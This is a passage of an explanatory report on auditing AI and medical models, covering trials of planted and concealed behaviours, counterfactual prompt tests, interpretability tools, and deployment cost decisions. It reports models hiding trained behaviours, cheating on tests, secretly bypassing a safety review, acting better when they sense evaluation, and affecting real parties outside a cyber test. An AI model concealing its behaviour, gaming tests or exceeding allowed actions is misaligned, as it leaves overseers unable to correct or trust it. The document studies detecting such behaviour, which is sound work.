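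Each behaviour has four versions. In two, the model learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and in the other two, from example conversations. The researchers also trained every model not to admit the behaviour when asked, using a weaker and a stronger method.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the basic configuration, it could only chat with the model, including by giving it standing instructions. Twelve other configurations each added one tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the agent had to make ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each configuration, or 11,648 times in all.

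### Results by tool

Three of the behavioural tools change how the agent prompts the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With text completion, the model continues plain text outside any conversation. The researchers also built an assisted version of each tool, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results to the agent. A fourth behavioural tool supplied 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program.

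| Tool added to basic chat | Success rate, all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |

One of the five inspection tools used a sparse autoencoder. Another, the logit lens, shows which words the model would produce if it stopped computing at an earlier layer. A third, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The last two steered the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it wrote. One direction was meant to make the model more honest, and the other to make it admit its behaviour.

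| Models | Average effect of the five inspection tools |
|---|---|
| Learned from documents, weaker concealment | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Learned from conversations, weaker concealment | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Learned from documents, stronger concealment | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Learned from conversations, stronger concealment | Fell by 3.8 points |

Since the four groups are the same size, the average effect across all 56 models was close to zero. Even the gain of 6.7 points in the first group is uncertain. It is based on 1,120 runs with inspection tools and 224 with basic chat, and if we treat those runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about zero to 14 points. The runs covered only 14 behaviours, so the gain for a behaviour outside that set is even less certain.

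The inspection tools behind this average differed widely, however. Steering towards honesty did harm, succeeding only 22.3% of the time across all models. In the first group it was 11 points worse than basic chat, which implies that the other four inspection tools averaged about 51% there. Most of their gain must have come from the activation oracle and the other form of steering, because the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped little in any group. An auditor who knew which inspection tools to choose would therefore have gained more than 6.7 points, but still much less than from assisted text completion, which reached 86.6% on the same models.

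The 86.6% is probably partly due to how the models were trained. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour is likely to write about that behaviour when asked to continue a document. The assisted tools gained much less on models trained on conversations. With stronger concealment, nine of the twelve tools did worse than basic chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. *AuditBench* is good evidence that assisted behavioural tools beat the inspection tools of early 2026 on some planted behaviours, but neither approach worked on the hardest models.

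The benchmark also does not measure false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the scoring did not penalise the agent for making nine wrong guesses alongside a right one. An auditor of a real model would have to investigate all ten guesses and might find that none was correct.

### Why good evidence did not always help

Before the full trial, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several causes in the records of the runs.

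The agent never tried unassisted text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, so the answers revealed nothing new. The assisted versions avoided this by generating varied prompts automatically, which explains much of their advantage.

Other tools drew the agent away from methods that were already working. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the model about a third as many test messages as agents without them, and half of these agents used those messages to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. With Petri, the agent identified a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not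 have, and the agent investigated those faults.

The agent also sometimes saw the right evidence but failed to understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed closely related features, for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. The agent misread behavioural evidence too. When Petri's summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent took it for flattery.

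In one case, a sparse autoencoder gave the agent a useful lead. The model being tested was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With basic chat, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, the agent asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. However, the researchers had developed their tools on 12 models that included this one, and assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

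The other case was the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's staff. No inspection tool helped. With assisted user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent tested how the model treated them. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle may have failed because they all read activations from the same 50 general prompts. A behaviour that depends on a particular kind of user may have little effect on the activations when no such user is present. Adebayo and colleagues had the same difficulty with classifiers when their test images did not contain the cue.

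### Behaviours that nobody planted

A planted behaviour gives researchers a known answer, but it may be unlike the faults that arise in ordinary training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, approached this problem from the other side. In August 2026 they released CHIVE, software that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary models and uses counterfactual tests to find its cause. It works in four steps:

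1. **Sample.** The software runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. After each edit the software collects 30 new responses, and another language model answers the fixed question for each one.
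4. **Verify.** A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One investigation concerned a short program that a user had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain. The program contained a function with two parameters, max and min, that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameter names are misleading because max is not the largest number the function can return.

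The agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else in the program. The error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1. Names such as "upper" and "lower" still produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These variations served as a control, showing that the meaning of the names mattered and not the act of renaming. The model had used the names as a shortcut instead of doing the arithmetic, and the test revealed this just as swapping markers revealed the COVID-19 classifier's shortcut.

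Other causes were less obvious. One model helped an employee secretly get round a safety review because its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Another turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed this to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

### Three inspection tools without uplift

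Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test inspection. They showed a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. Half of the edits had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and the other half by no more than 15. Opus 4.8 made its predictions first from the conversation alone, then with up to five uses of an inspection tool.

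The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the natural-language autoencoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One part of it describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The two parts are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, which pushes the description to carry as much of the activation's information as possible.

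The table shows how each tool changed the AUC of Opus 4.8's predictions on 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma.

| Tool | Change in AUC, main setting | Range over all settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | −0.005 | −0.005 to −0.001 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | −0.012 | −0.012 to −0.006 |
| Sparse autoencoder | −0.005 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

Every 95% confidence interval included zero. The result was similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but this produced no uplift either. In *AuditBench*, a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might have made better use of inspection. Much stronger models did not do so in CHIVE, although their task was different.

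The tools did change some predictions. In some cases they revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised, but in about as many they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected the two. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6%. Again, showing that a model encodes information does not show that the model uses it. A tool might show that the model represents the names max and min and the idea of a range, which anyone reading the program would expect, but this would not show that the names caused the mistake.

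Training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour made them about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same data predicted these changes equally well, so there was no sign that a model has better information about itself than an outsider can learn.

### Objections to both trials

Inspection did better in auditing games than in CHIVE, and Karvonen and colleagues think this is because planted behaviours are easier to see in the activations. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can list the concepts active just before it answers and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. A behaviour that arose naturally produces no such out-of-place concept when its cause is an ordinary part of the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that brief, narrow training may make their models easier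 to audit than models whose faults developed more gradually. This objection weakens the positive results for both inspection and behavioural testing, since assisted text completion probably benefited from the planted documents too.

CHIVE could be unfair to inspection because Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, excluding steering and every other method that alters them. They had a good reason, since a predictor that could alter the prompt or the activations could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. But auditors often confirm a cause by altering activations. In *AuditBench*, steering a model to admit its behaviour was one of the two best inspection tools, and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.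 CHIVE's result therefore applies to three tools that read activations, not to inspection as a whole.

The trial compared these tools with a language model reading a conversation, not with a behavioural test. Counterfactual tests supplied the correct answers. For someone who can edit the prompt, the practical lesson is to do so and see whether the output changes, which takes minutes and costs little. The result is more worrying for questions that no edit can settle. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool's failure on questions with checkable answers is a reason to trust it less on the rest.

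A defender of inspection could argue that its purpose is to suggest causes nobody has thought of, while CHIVE measures whether it can judge a cause someone has already proposed. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model misbehaved. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training data whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses had not. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. For every case, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

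This shows that the tool was less necessary in those cases than it seemed, but there were only four, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. Someone also had to notice each behaviour before anyone could explain it. CHIVE covers only behaviour that looks odd in the output and occurs often, and it keeps only cases that a clean edit can explain. The trial would therefore exclude faults that seldom show in the output, which are the ones where inspection would add the most.

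### How developers use inspection now

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards this kind of problem. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) explains that the team used to aim to understand fully how neural networks work and now favours research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Nanda describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

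One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, tests that rely on reading this reasoning will miss more problems.

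The clearest case of inspection finding something that reading the output had missed involves a model's awareness of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the natural-language autoencoder to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. The tool's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and the researchers supported the finding with independent methods. In a separate trial on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than agents without it.

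Anthropic now reports a measure of models' awareness of being tested in its system cards, the documents it publishes on a new model's abilities and safety. An investigator with inspection tools reviews each conversation from an automated audit, and a language model scores the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' output connected test awareness with a particular choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2 reached this score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

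This is a large share, but cheema reasonably objects that the system card hardly estimates the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. CHIVE found that descriptions of activations seldom state what caused a behaviour, so a judge who connects awareness with a choice may be inferring the link from the two appearing together. A score of 6 is better treated as a tentative finding until someone reduces the awareness, for example by steering, and measures whether the choices change.

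A behavioural test can partly show whether a model relies on shortcuts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line explained that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, so peralice calls the results tentative.

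If the effect is general, signs of a test act much like a hospital's marker in a same-site test. They are present whenever developers measure the model and absent when people use it, so the model behaves better in tests than it will in use. Testers can add such signs, as peralice did, but they can't be sure they have removed them all. Inspection has an advantage here because developers can use it to look directly for the model's awareness of being tested and, with steering, try to suppress it.

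Developers also use inspection after something has gone wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. Lindsey cites this as an example of the investigations his team now spends its time on, which often depend on what influenced a model when it acted. Behavioural testing found the fault in this case, and the internal investigation followed to explain it.

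### What carries over to classifiers

The ranking of tools in *AuditBench* is weak evidence about which tools would work on X-ray classifiers. Its best tools work by getting a model to write, and a classifier produces only a score. An auditor in an auditing game also looks for an unknown behaviour, whereas an auditor of a classifier knows what the output should be and looks for the part of the input that produces it. Results on the models with stronger concealment are a poor guide too, because classifiers do not conceal anything under questioning.

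How a model learned its behaviour matters more. A classifier learns a shortcut from labelled examples, which are closer to example conversations than to documents describing a behaviour. Inspection tools made almost no difference on the models that learned from conversations, even with weaker concealment. The analogy is loose, but it gives no reason to expect the 6.7-point gain to carry over to classifiers. Trials that plant a tag or a stripe in a classifier's training images are better evidence, because the network learns the planted shortcut the same way it would learn a natural one.

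The difficulty of turning evidence into a correct explanation probably carries over from image classifiers to language models. The agent saw features for programming problems but missed the cheating, much as study participants saw attribution maps of faulty dog classifiers but did not reject the classifiers. A hospital that buys an inspection tool should therefore want evidence that people using it reach correct conclusions, not just that its output contains the answer.

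CHIVE is closer to the classifier problem because it looks for the feature of an input that drives an output. But it starts from responses that look wrong, and a classifier that relies on a marker gives the right diagnosis on every film from its own hospital, so a similar search would find nothing to investigate. CHIVE's predictor could also read the whole conversation and often guess the cause, which nobody can do with an X-ray when the cue is the patient's race or a faint difference in contrast. An inspection tool might add more in such cases, where people see little for themselves and it is hard to edit the cue without changing anything else, but neither trial tested this.

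## Costs, and when an inspection changes the deployment decision

An inspection is worth paying for only if its result could change what a developer or hospital does next. Whether it is worth its price also depends on how often it is wrong and what cheaper tests would have found.

### What each check needs

| Check | Data and labels | Access to the model | Where most of the effort goes |
|---|---|---|---|
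| External validation | Cases from another site with reliable diagnoses | Running it | Obtaining and labelling the cases |
| Counterfactual test | Inputs without diagnoses, and a suspected cue | Running it | Making clean edits and control edits |
| Stress test | Labelled cases | Running it | Choosing realistic changes |
| Attribution maps, concept directions | Reference images, some labelled for the concept | Activations and usually gradients | Experts judging what the results mean |
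| Ablation | Inputs with and without the cue | Altering activations | Running controls |
| Comparison with a clean model | Training data in which cue and label are unrelated | The training procedure | Training more models |

Published prices are scarce, and most cover behavioural tests. Labels can be a large expense in external validation, but *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of ecological studies, found that reported budgets almost never included the labels used for validation. *FLARE* (Idoko, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of a same-site test set for a model that detects blocked brain arteries on CT scans. The estimate for 344 patients was about CA$8,769 (range CA$6,646 to CA$10,915), or CA$25 per patient. An outside test would probably cost more, because a second hospital has to agree to share its records and then prepare them.

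Labelling a test set costs more when the disease is rare. Labelling the roughly 15,600 films needed to halve the width of the confidence interval in the Indiana pneumonia test would cost about $26,000 if a radiologist spent one minute on each film at $100 an hour.

Some evaluations need much more time per case. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing 3,108 scoring guides for AI-written clinical notes. Each guide took about 18 minutes and cost $29.50, whereas a language model wrote guides for about $0.02 each. Using AI to label X-rays might save as much, but the labelling model could rely on the same shortcut as the model under test, and the two would then agree because of the shortcut.

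Counterfactual tests on text are cheap. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1.90 per CHIVE investigation: $0.20 to find the odd behaviour, $0.96 to run the experiments and $0.75 to have a language model check the conclusion five times. They think one check would probably be enough, which would cut the total to about $1.30. A version with fewer experiments cost $0.90. These prices exclude the cost of running the tested model, which they ran on their own machines. There seems to be no published price for the equivalent test on X-rays, where someone must also adapt an image generator and examine its edits.

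### The labour in an inspection

No one seems to have published the full cost of inspecting a medical classifier either. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe the work involved. Their software computes how much each internal feature contributed to each prediction, then groups images that the network handled similarly. Experts look at the unusual groups and decide whether each reflects a shortcut or a rare but legitimate sign of disease.

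Suppose the experts find a group of skin lesions photographed beside a ruler. The software uses these images to fit a concept direction for rulers and ranks the remaining images by how well they match it. People check the top-ranked images, correct the labels, refit the direction and repeat. This saves them from searching all 25,331 images in the collection, but they still have to make the initial judgement.

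Labelling time also depends on what the labels are for. Fitting a concept direction only requires an annotator to record whether each image contains the cue. Some methods of repairing the model need an outline of the cue in every affected image, which takes much longer. The software can draft these outlines, but someone has to check them. When the cue was the black area around a microscope's circular view, the software marked only its border.

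One method may not be enough, because a shortcut that dominates a model's predictions can look normal. Pahde and colleagues added noise to half of the heart tracings for one condition. When they grouped the tracings, the noisy ones formed a large, ordinary-looking cluster instead of an outlier. Grouping the network's internal features exposed the noise. The researchers eventually detected every cue they studied, but they had planted several and knew the others from earlier work. An auditor without that knowledge would have to run several methods and review more groups.

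Computing is a minor expense for most image classifiers, unless the auditor has to train comparison models. It matters more for large language models. *Paying for clinical AI* mentions one case of local AI hosting in which the servers cost over $200,000 and staff salaries exceeded $100,000 a year. These are the costs of running a model, but a hospital would need similar equipment to read a large model's activations on its own premises.

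*Beyond Ethics* (2025) budgets $850,000 for a clinical trial of an eye-screening system at ten or more sites, plus $150,000 to include under-served populations. It budgets $80,000 for features that explain the system's decisions, plus $20,000 for additions such as checks for confounders. These are planning estimates, not measured costs, and building explanations into a product is different from auditing it. The tenfold gap is therefore weak evidence that inspection is cheaper, and an inspection would not supply the performance figures that a trial does.

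### A worked decision

A bad model here is one that relies on a shortcut heavily enough to do harm in use. Suppose that deploying a good model is worth $200,000, deploying a bad one costs $1 million, and refusing a model is worth nothing. Suppose also that inspection flags 60% of bad models and 20% of good ones.

With these values, deploying has a positive expected value as long as the estimated chance that the model is bad is below one in six. At one in six, the expected gain of 20 × 5/6 equals the expected loss of 100 × 1/6. An inspection can change the decision only if it moves the estimated chance from one side of one in six to the other.

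Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are bad, and that deploying a good model gains 20 while deploying a bad one loses 100. Deploying them all would yield 80 × 20 − 20 × 100 = −400, or −4 per candidate, so without an inspection the owner should deploy none and get 0. An inspection flags 12 of the bad models and 16 of the good ones. Deploying only the 72 unflagged models yields 64 × 20 − 8 × 100 = 480, or 4.8 per original candidate. The inspection makes deployment worthwhile because an unflagged model has an 11% chance of being bad, which is below the break-even rate of about 17%.

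Now suppose that only 5 of the 100 models are bad. Deploying them all is worth 95 × 20 − 5 × 100 = 1,400, or 14 per model. Inspection flags 3 bad models and 19 good ones. Blocking every flagged model leaves 76 × 20 − 2 × 100 = 1,320, or 13.2 per model, which is worse than not inspecting. The owner avoids losses of 300 but gives up gains of 380. A flagged model still has an 86% chance of being good, so an owner who knows nothing else about it should deploy it.

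The result changes if the owner tests the flagged models instead of rejecting them all. If a counterfactual test classifies each flagged model correctly, the owner deploys all 95 good models and only the 2 bad models that inspection missed. The total is 95 × 20 − 2 × 100 = 1,700, or 17 per candidate. With the same error rates, inspection now adds 3 per candidate instead of subtracting 0.8.

Inspection is therefore more useful for raising suspicions to test than for deciding whether to reject a model. A false alarm then leads to an extra test instead of the loss of a good model. In this example, inspecting every candidate and testing those flagged gains the owner $30,000 per candidate before costs. Since 22 of every 100 models are flagged, this is worthwhile if one inspection plus 0.22 of a counterfactual test costs less than $30,000. But the flag has to identify something testable. An owner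 can check whether a network responds to the letter in the corner of a film, but can do little with a report that its activations look unusual.

### Changing the assumptions

The table gives the value per candidate before subtracting the cost of the checks. If a row has only negative figures, the owner should reject all the models.

| Assumptions | Deploy without inspection | Block every flagged model | Test every flag |
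|---|---|---|---|
| 5% bad | 14 | 13.2 | 17 |
| 10% bad | 8 | 10.4 | 14 |
| 20% bad | −4 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 40% bad | −28 | −6.4 | −4 |
| 5% bad, inspection flags only 5% of good models | 14 | 16.1 | 17 |
| 5% bad, inspection catches only 20% of bad models | 14 | 11.2 | 15 |
| 5% bad, each bad model costs 400 | −1 | 7.2 | 11 |

With the original error rates and payoffs, blocking flagged models is the best use of an untested flag only when about 6% to 29% of candidates are bad. Below that range, the owner should deploy even flagged models, and above it, the owner should refuse even unflagged ones. Testing the flags helps over a wider range, but once more than a third of candidates are bad, the bad models that inspection misses do too much damage.

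The counterfactual test doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it confirms only 70% of the justified flags and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. If 5% of candidates are bad, the value is 15.7, still better than 14.

A more serious problem is that the example assumes the owner has no other test. Suppose the owner first edits the obvious cues, such as markers and chest drains, and this catches half of the bad models with no false alarms. If 5% of models are bad, this step is worth 16.5. Inspecting the remaining models and testing whatever the inspection flags adds 1.5 if inspection still catches 60% of the remaining bad models, but only 0.5 if it catches 20%. The lower figure seems more realistic, because in trials with planted shortcuts most tools did better on cues that the auditor already suspected.

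Owners who can repair a model gain more from inspection. If a repair costs 5, each bad model they catch is worth 15 instead of 0. When 20% of models are bad, this raises the value of testing every flag from 8 to 9.8. A hospital that buys a finished product gets this benefit only if the vendor makes the repair.

### Where the rates could come from

Nobody knows what share of candidate models rely dangerously on shortcuts. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, the performance of 24% of radiology algorithms fell by at least 0.10 on outside data. That figure is only a rough guide, because the survey does not show how many of the losses came from shortcuts.

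Trials with planted shortcuts could supply the detection and false-alarm rates. The design used by Adebayo and colleagues already includes faulty and clean networks, so auditors would only need to judge each one. *AuditBench* would need some models with no planted behaviour. Neither would give the rates for natural shortcuts that nobody has thought of. *RadEdit* and the pacemaker experiments by Weng and colleagues come closest to showing how reliably a counterfactual test can confirm or rule out a flagged shortcut on an X-ray. That reliability is also unknown for cues spread over the whole image.

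Developers can estimate some of these rates for their own tools by planting a shortcut in some copies of a model and asking auditors to pick them out from clean copies. Small trials give only rough estimates. If auditors catch 12 of 20 faulty copies, the detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%.

### The value of more test cases

*Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to the external validation of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors could use the model to choose whom to treat more aggressively, or they could treat everyone that way. The paper compares these policies by net benefit, which counts the correctly treated patients and subtracts a penalty for each unnecessary treatment. If doctors treat anyone whose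 risk exceeds 2%, they implicitly accept 49 unnecessary treatments for each patient who needs one, so the penalty is 1/49.

In a test on 500 patients, the model's net benefit was 0.0692 per patient, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone. Resampling the data suggested a 24% chance that treating everyone was really better. Using the model was still the best choice on the evidence, but knowing for certain which option was best would have added an expected 0.0005 per patient. Over the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, that gain is equivalent to 400 more correctly treated patients.

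Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025) calculated how the value of a test depends on its size in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*. For the same kind of heart-attack model, data on 1,000 patients had an expected value of 0.00101 per patient, or about 806 correctly treated patients a year nationally. This exceeds the earlier figure of 0.0005 for perfect knowledge, so the later calculation must have started from greater uncertainty. Data beyond 4,000 patients added little.

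A hospital that treats 500 heart attacks a year would gain only about half a patient a year from the same 1,000 cases. A developer that sells to the whole country can therefore justify a much larger test than any single customer can. The calculation covers only the uncertainty from a finite sample, so it does not apply to a shortcut that the test data share with the training data.

*Decision curve analysis* calls this kind of calculation relatively complex and little used for prediction models. It suggests reporting the probability that the model is the best of the available policies, which was 76% in the example with 500 patients.

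### An owner with full access

A developer with the training data and the weights can run every check, and should begin with those that are cheap and could settle the matter:

1. Check the data. See whether the hospital, scanner or department alone predicts the label, and calculate the same-site AUC within each hospital.
2. Run counterfactual tests, with control edits, on every cue that the data or past experience suggests.
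3. Test the model on outside data in which those cues have a weaker link to the label.
4. Inspect the model with at least two tools, after trying them on a copy with a planted shortcut.
5. Run a counterfactual test on each new candidate. If it confirms a shortcut, repair the model and return to step 2.

Inspection comes fourth because it takes expert time and may only find cues that the earlier steps would have caught. It should come sooner if the same-site score is implausibly high or if the model does badly elsewhere for no apparent reason. In either case, the developer has a problem but no cue to edit.

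The developer should stop and repair the model as soon as a confirmed shortcut would make the expected harm of deployment greater than the expected benefit, without checking the rest of the list. Looking at the affected diagnosis separately helps the developer judge this. When Pahde and colleagues added their noise to every heart tracing in the test set, overall accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, but the model wrongly diagnosed the affected condition in 43% of patients without it, up from almost none.

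If a tool misses the planted shortcut, the developer should drop it. Otherwise, the developer can stop inspecting after a fixed number of candidates in a row, such as 20, have failed their counterfactual tests. If all candidates were equally promising, 20 failures would mean with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of the candidates were real. Since the tool ranks its candidates, those further down the list should be even less promising. The model may still rely on a shortcut, but another round with the same tool is unlikely to be worth the effort.

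### A hospital buying a closed product

A hospital should first decide whether it would want the product if it worked. Idoko and colleagues estimated that the stroke model would break even at about 3,992 patients a year. A hospital with fewer patients that expects only financial savings could turn it down before paying for any tests.

Next, the hospital should find out where the training data came from, especially whether the positive and negative cases came from different places. It can then run the product on its own past records. According to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, this doesn't require installing the product in the clinical workflow. The statement recommends comparing the results with the regulator's documents and looking mainly at how often the product's positive and negative results are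 right, because that is what radiologists will notice.

To look for shortcuts, the hospital should also split these results by suspected cues, such as chest drains or scanner type. If the vendor allows it, staff can also submit edited images. A product that passes can run in silent mode. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends also using this period to see how the system handles failures, and agreeing beforehand who will review unusable scans.

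The hospital cannot inspect a closed product itself, so it would have to ask the vendor to do it, and it should ask only when these tests leave a specific question unanswered. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that no standard process exists for auditing the findings of such inspections, so a vendor's assurance that it has inspected the model is weak evidence by itself. The hospital can ask whether the vendor tried the method on a randomised network, used a random sample of cases and confirmed the result with edited inputs. It may be able to repeat the edits on its own images.

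The hospital should write its stopping rules before it sees any results. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that each step have named people responsible for it and a rule for escalating or stopping. For example, the hospital could reject the product if the whole confidence interval for its sensitivity is below the acceptable minimum, and proceed to silent mode if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the minimum, staff can label more cases until the next batch would cost more than it is likely to be worth. They need a statistical method designed for repeated checks, because stopping at the first favourable result would make the product look better than it is. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* describes such methods, along with ways to choose the cases that most need an expert's label.

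Stanford's hospital system reviews candidate models in stages and recommends after each stage whether to continue. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the first six candidates went on to planning and implementation. The reviews involve clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, financial analysts and ethicists, a team few small hospitals could assemble. Many hospitals do much less. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a survey in which 61% of hospitals that used AI or predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias.

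### A user who reaches the model through an interface

Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs is limited to behavioural tests. They should start with the inputs that matter most in practice, list the features that ought to be irrelevant, and change them one at a time. A language model can suggest more features to change. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model would rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to come close to the cause of an odd behaviour. This prediction is based on four cases, but each guess takes little effort.

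Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the user has to run each version of a prompt repeatedly. CHIVE collects 30 responses per version, which is enough to detect large effects. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two versions is about 25 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 10 points either way takes about 190 responses per version. Trying many cues with 30 responses per version, and collecting larger samples only for those that seem to matter, takes fewer responses than using large samples for every cue.

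The user should decide before testing how large an effect would be unacceptable. If a cue's effect clearly exceeds that limit, the user can stop testing and either remove the cue from every input or not use the model for the task. If the intervals for all the listed cues rule out an effect that large, the user can stop testing and start using the model. The results apply only to the version tested, so the user should repeat the most important tests whenever the provider changes the model.

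## Whether inspection should be required before deployment

Inspection can be useful even if regulators should not require it for every product. Supporters of a requirement have to show that inspection provides evidence that behavioural tests cannot, and those who would rely on validation have to show that it would catch a model that relies on a shortcut.

### The argument from shared shortcuts

The researchers who found the COVID-19 markers support inspection. In Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts*, their senior researcher, Su-In Lee, calls explainable AI "an essential tool" for using such models safely. Explainable AI covers methods, such as attribution maps, that show what a model's predictions depend on. The argument for inspection is that a model can pass external validation if its shortcut also works at the new hospital, so someone has to check what the model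 is using.

A well-known example from hospital records supports this concern. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. They had died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they received extra treatment. Data from other hospitals that treat these patients the same way would show the same pattern, so the network could pass external validation and then recommend sending home patients who needed urgent care.

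The example shows that external validation is not enough, but not that inspection is necessary. A tester could change "asthma" from no to yes in a set of records and see the predicted risk fall. Neither inspection nor validation can settle whether this is a fault until someone specifies what the model is for. The lower risk is correct if the hospital wants to predict deaths under its usual care, but dangerous if it wants to decide who needs intensive care.

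The COVID-19 study also only partly supports requiring inspection. Joseph Janizek, one of its lead researchers, told the Allen School that "worst-case confounding" lets a model learn to recognise datasets instead of disease. A regulator could have found that problem by asking where the positive and negative films came from. Inspection did help the researchers notice the position of the shoulders, but they needed edited films to confirm that it mattered.

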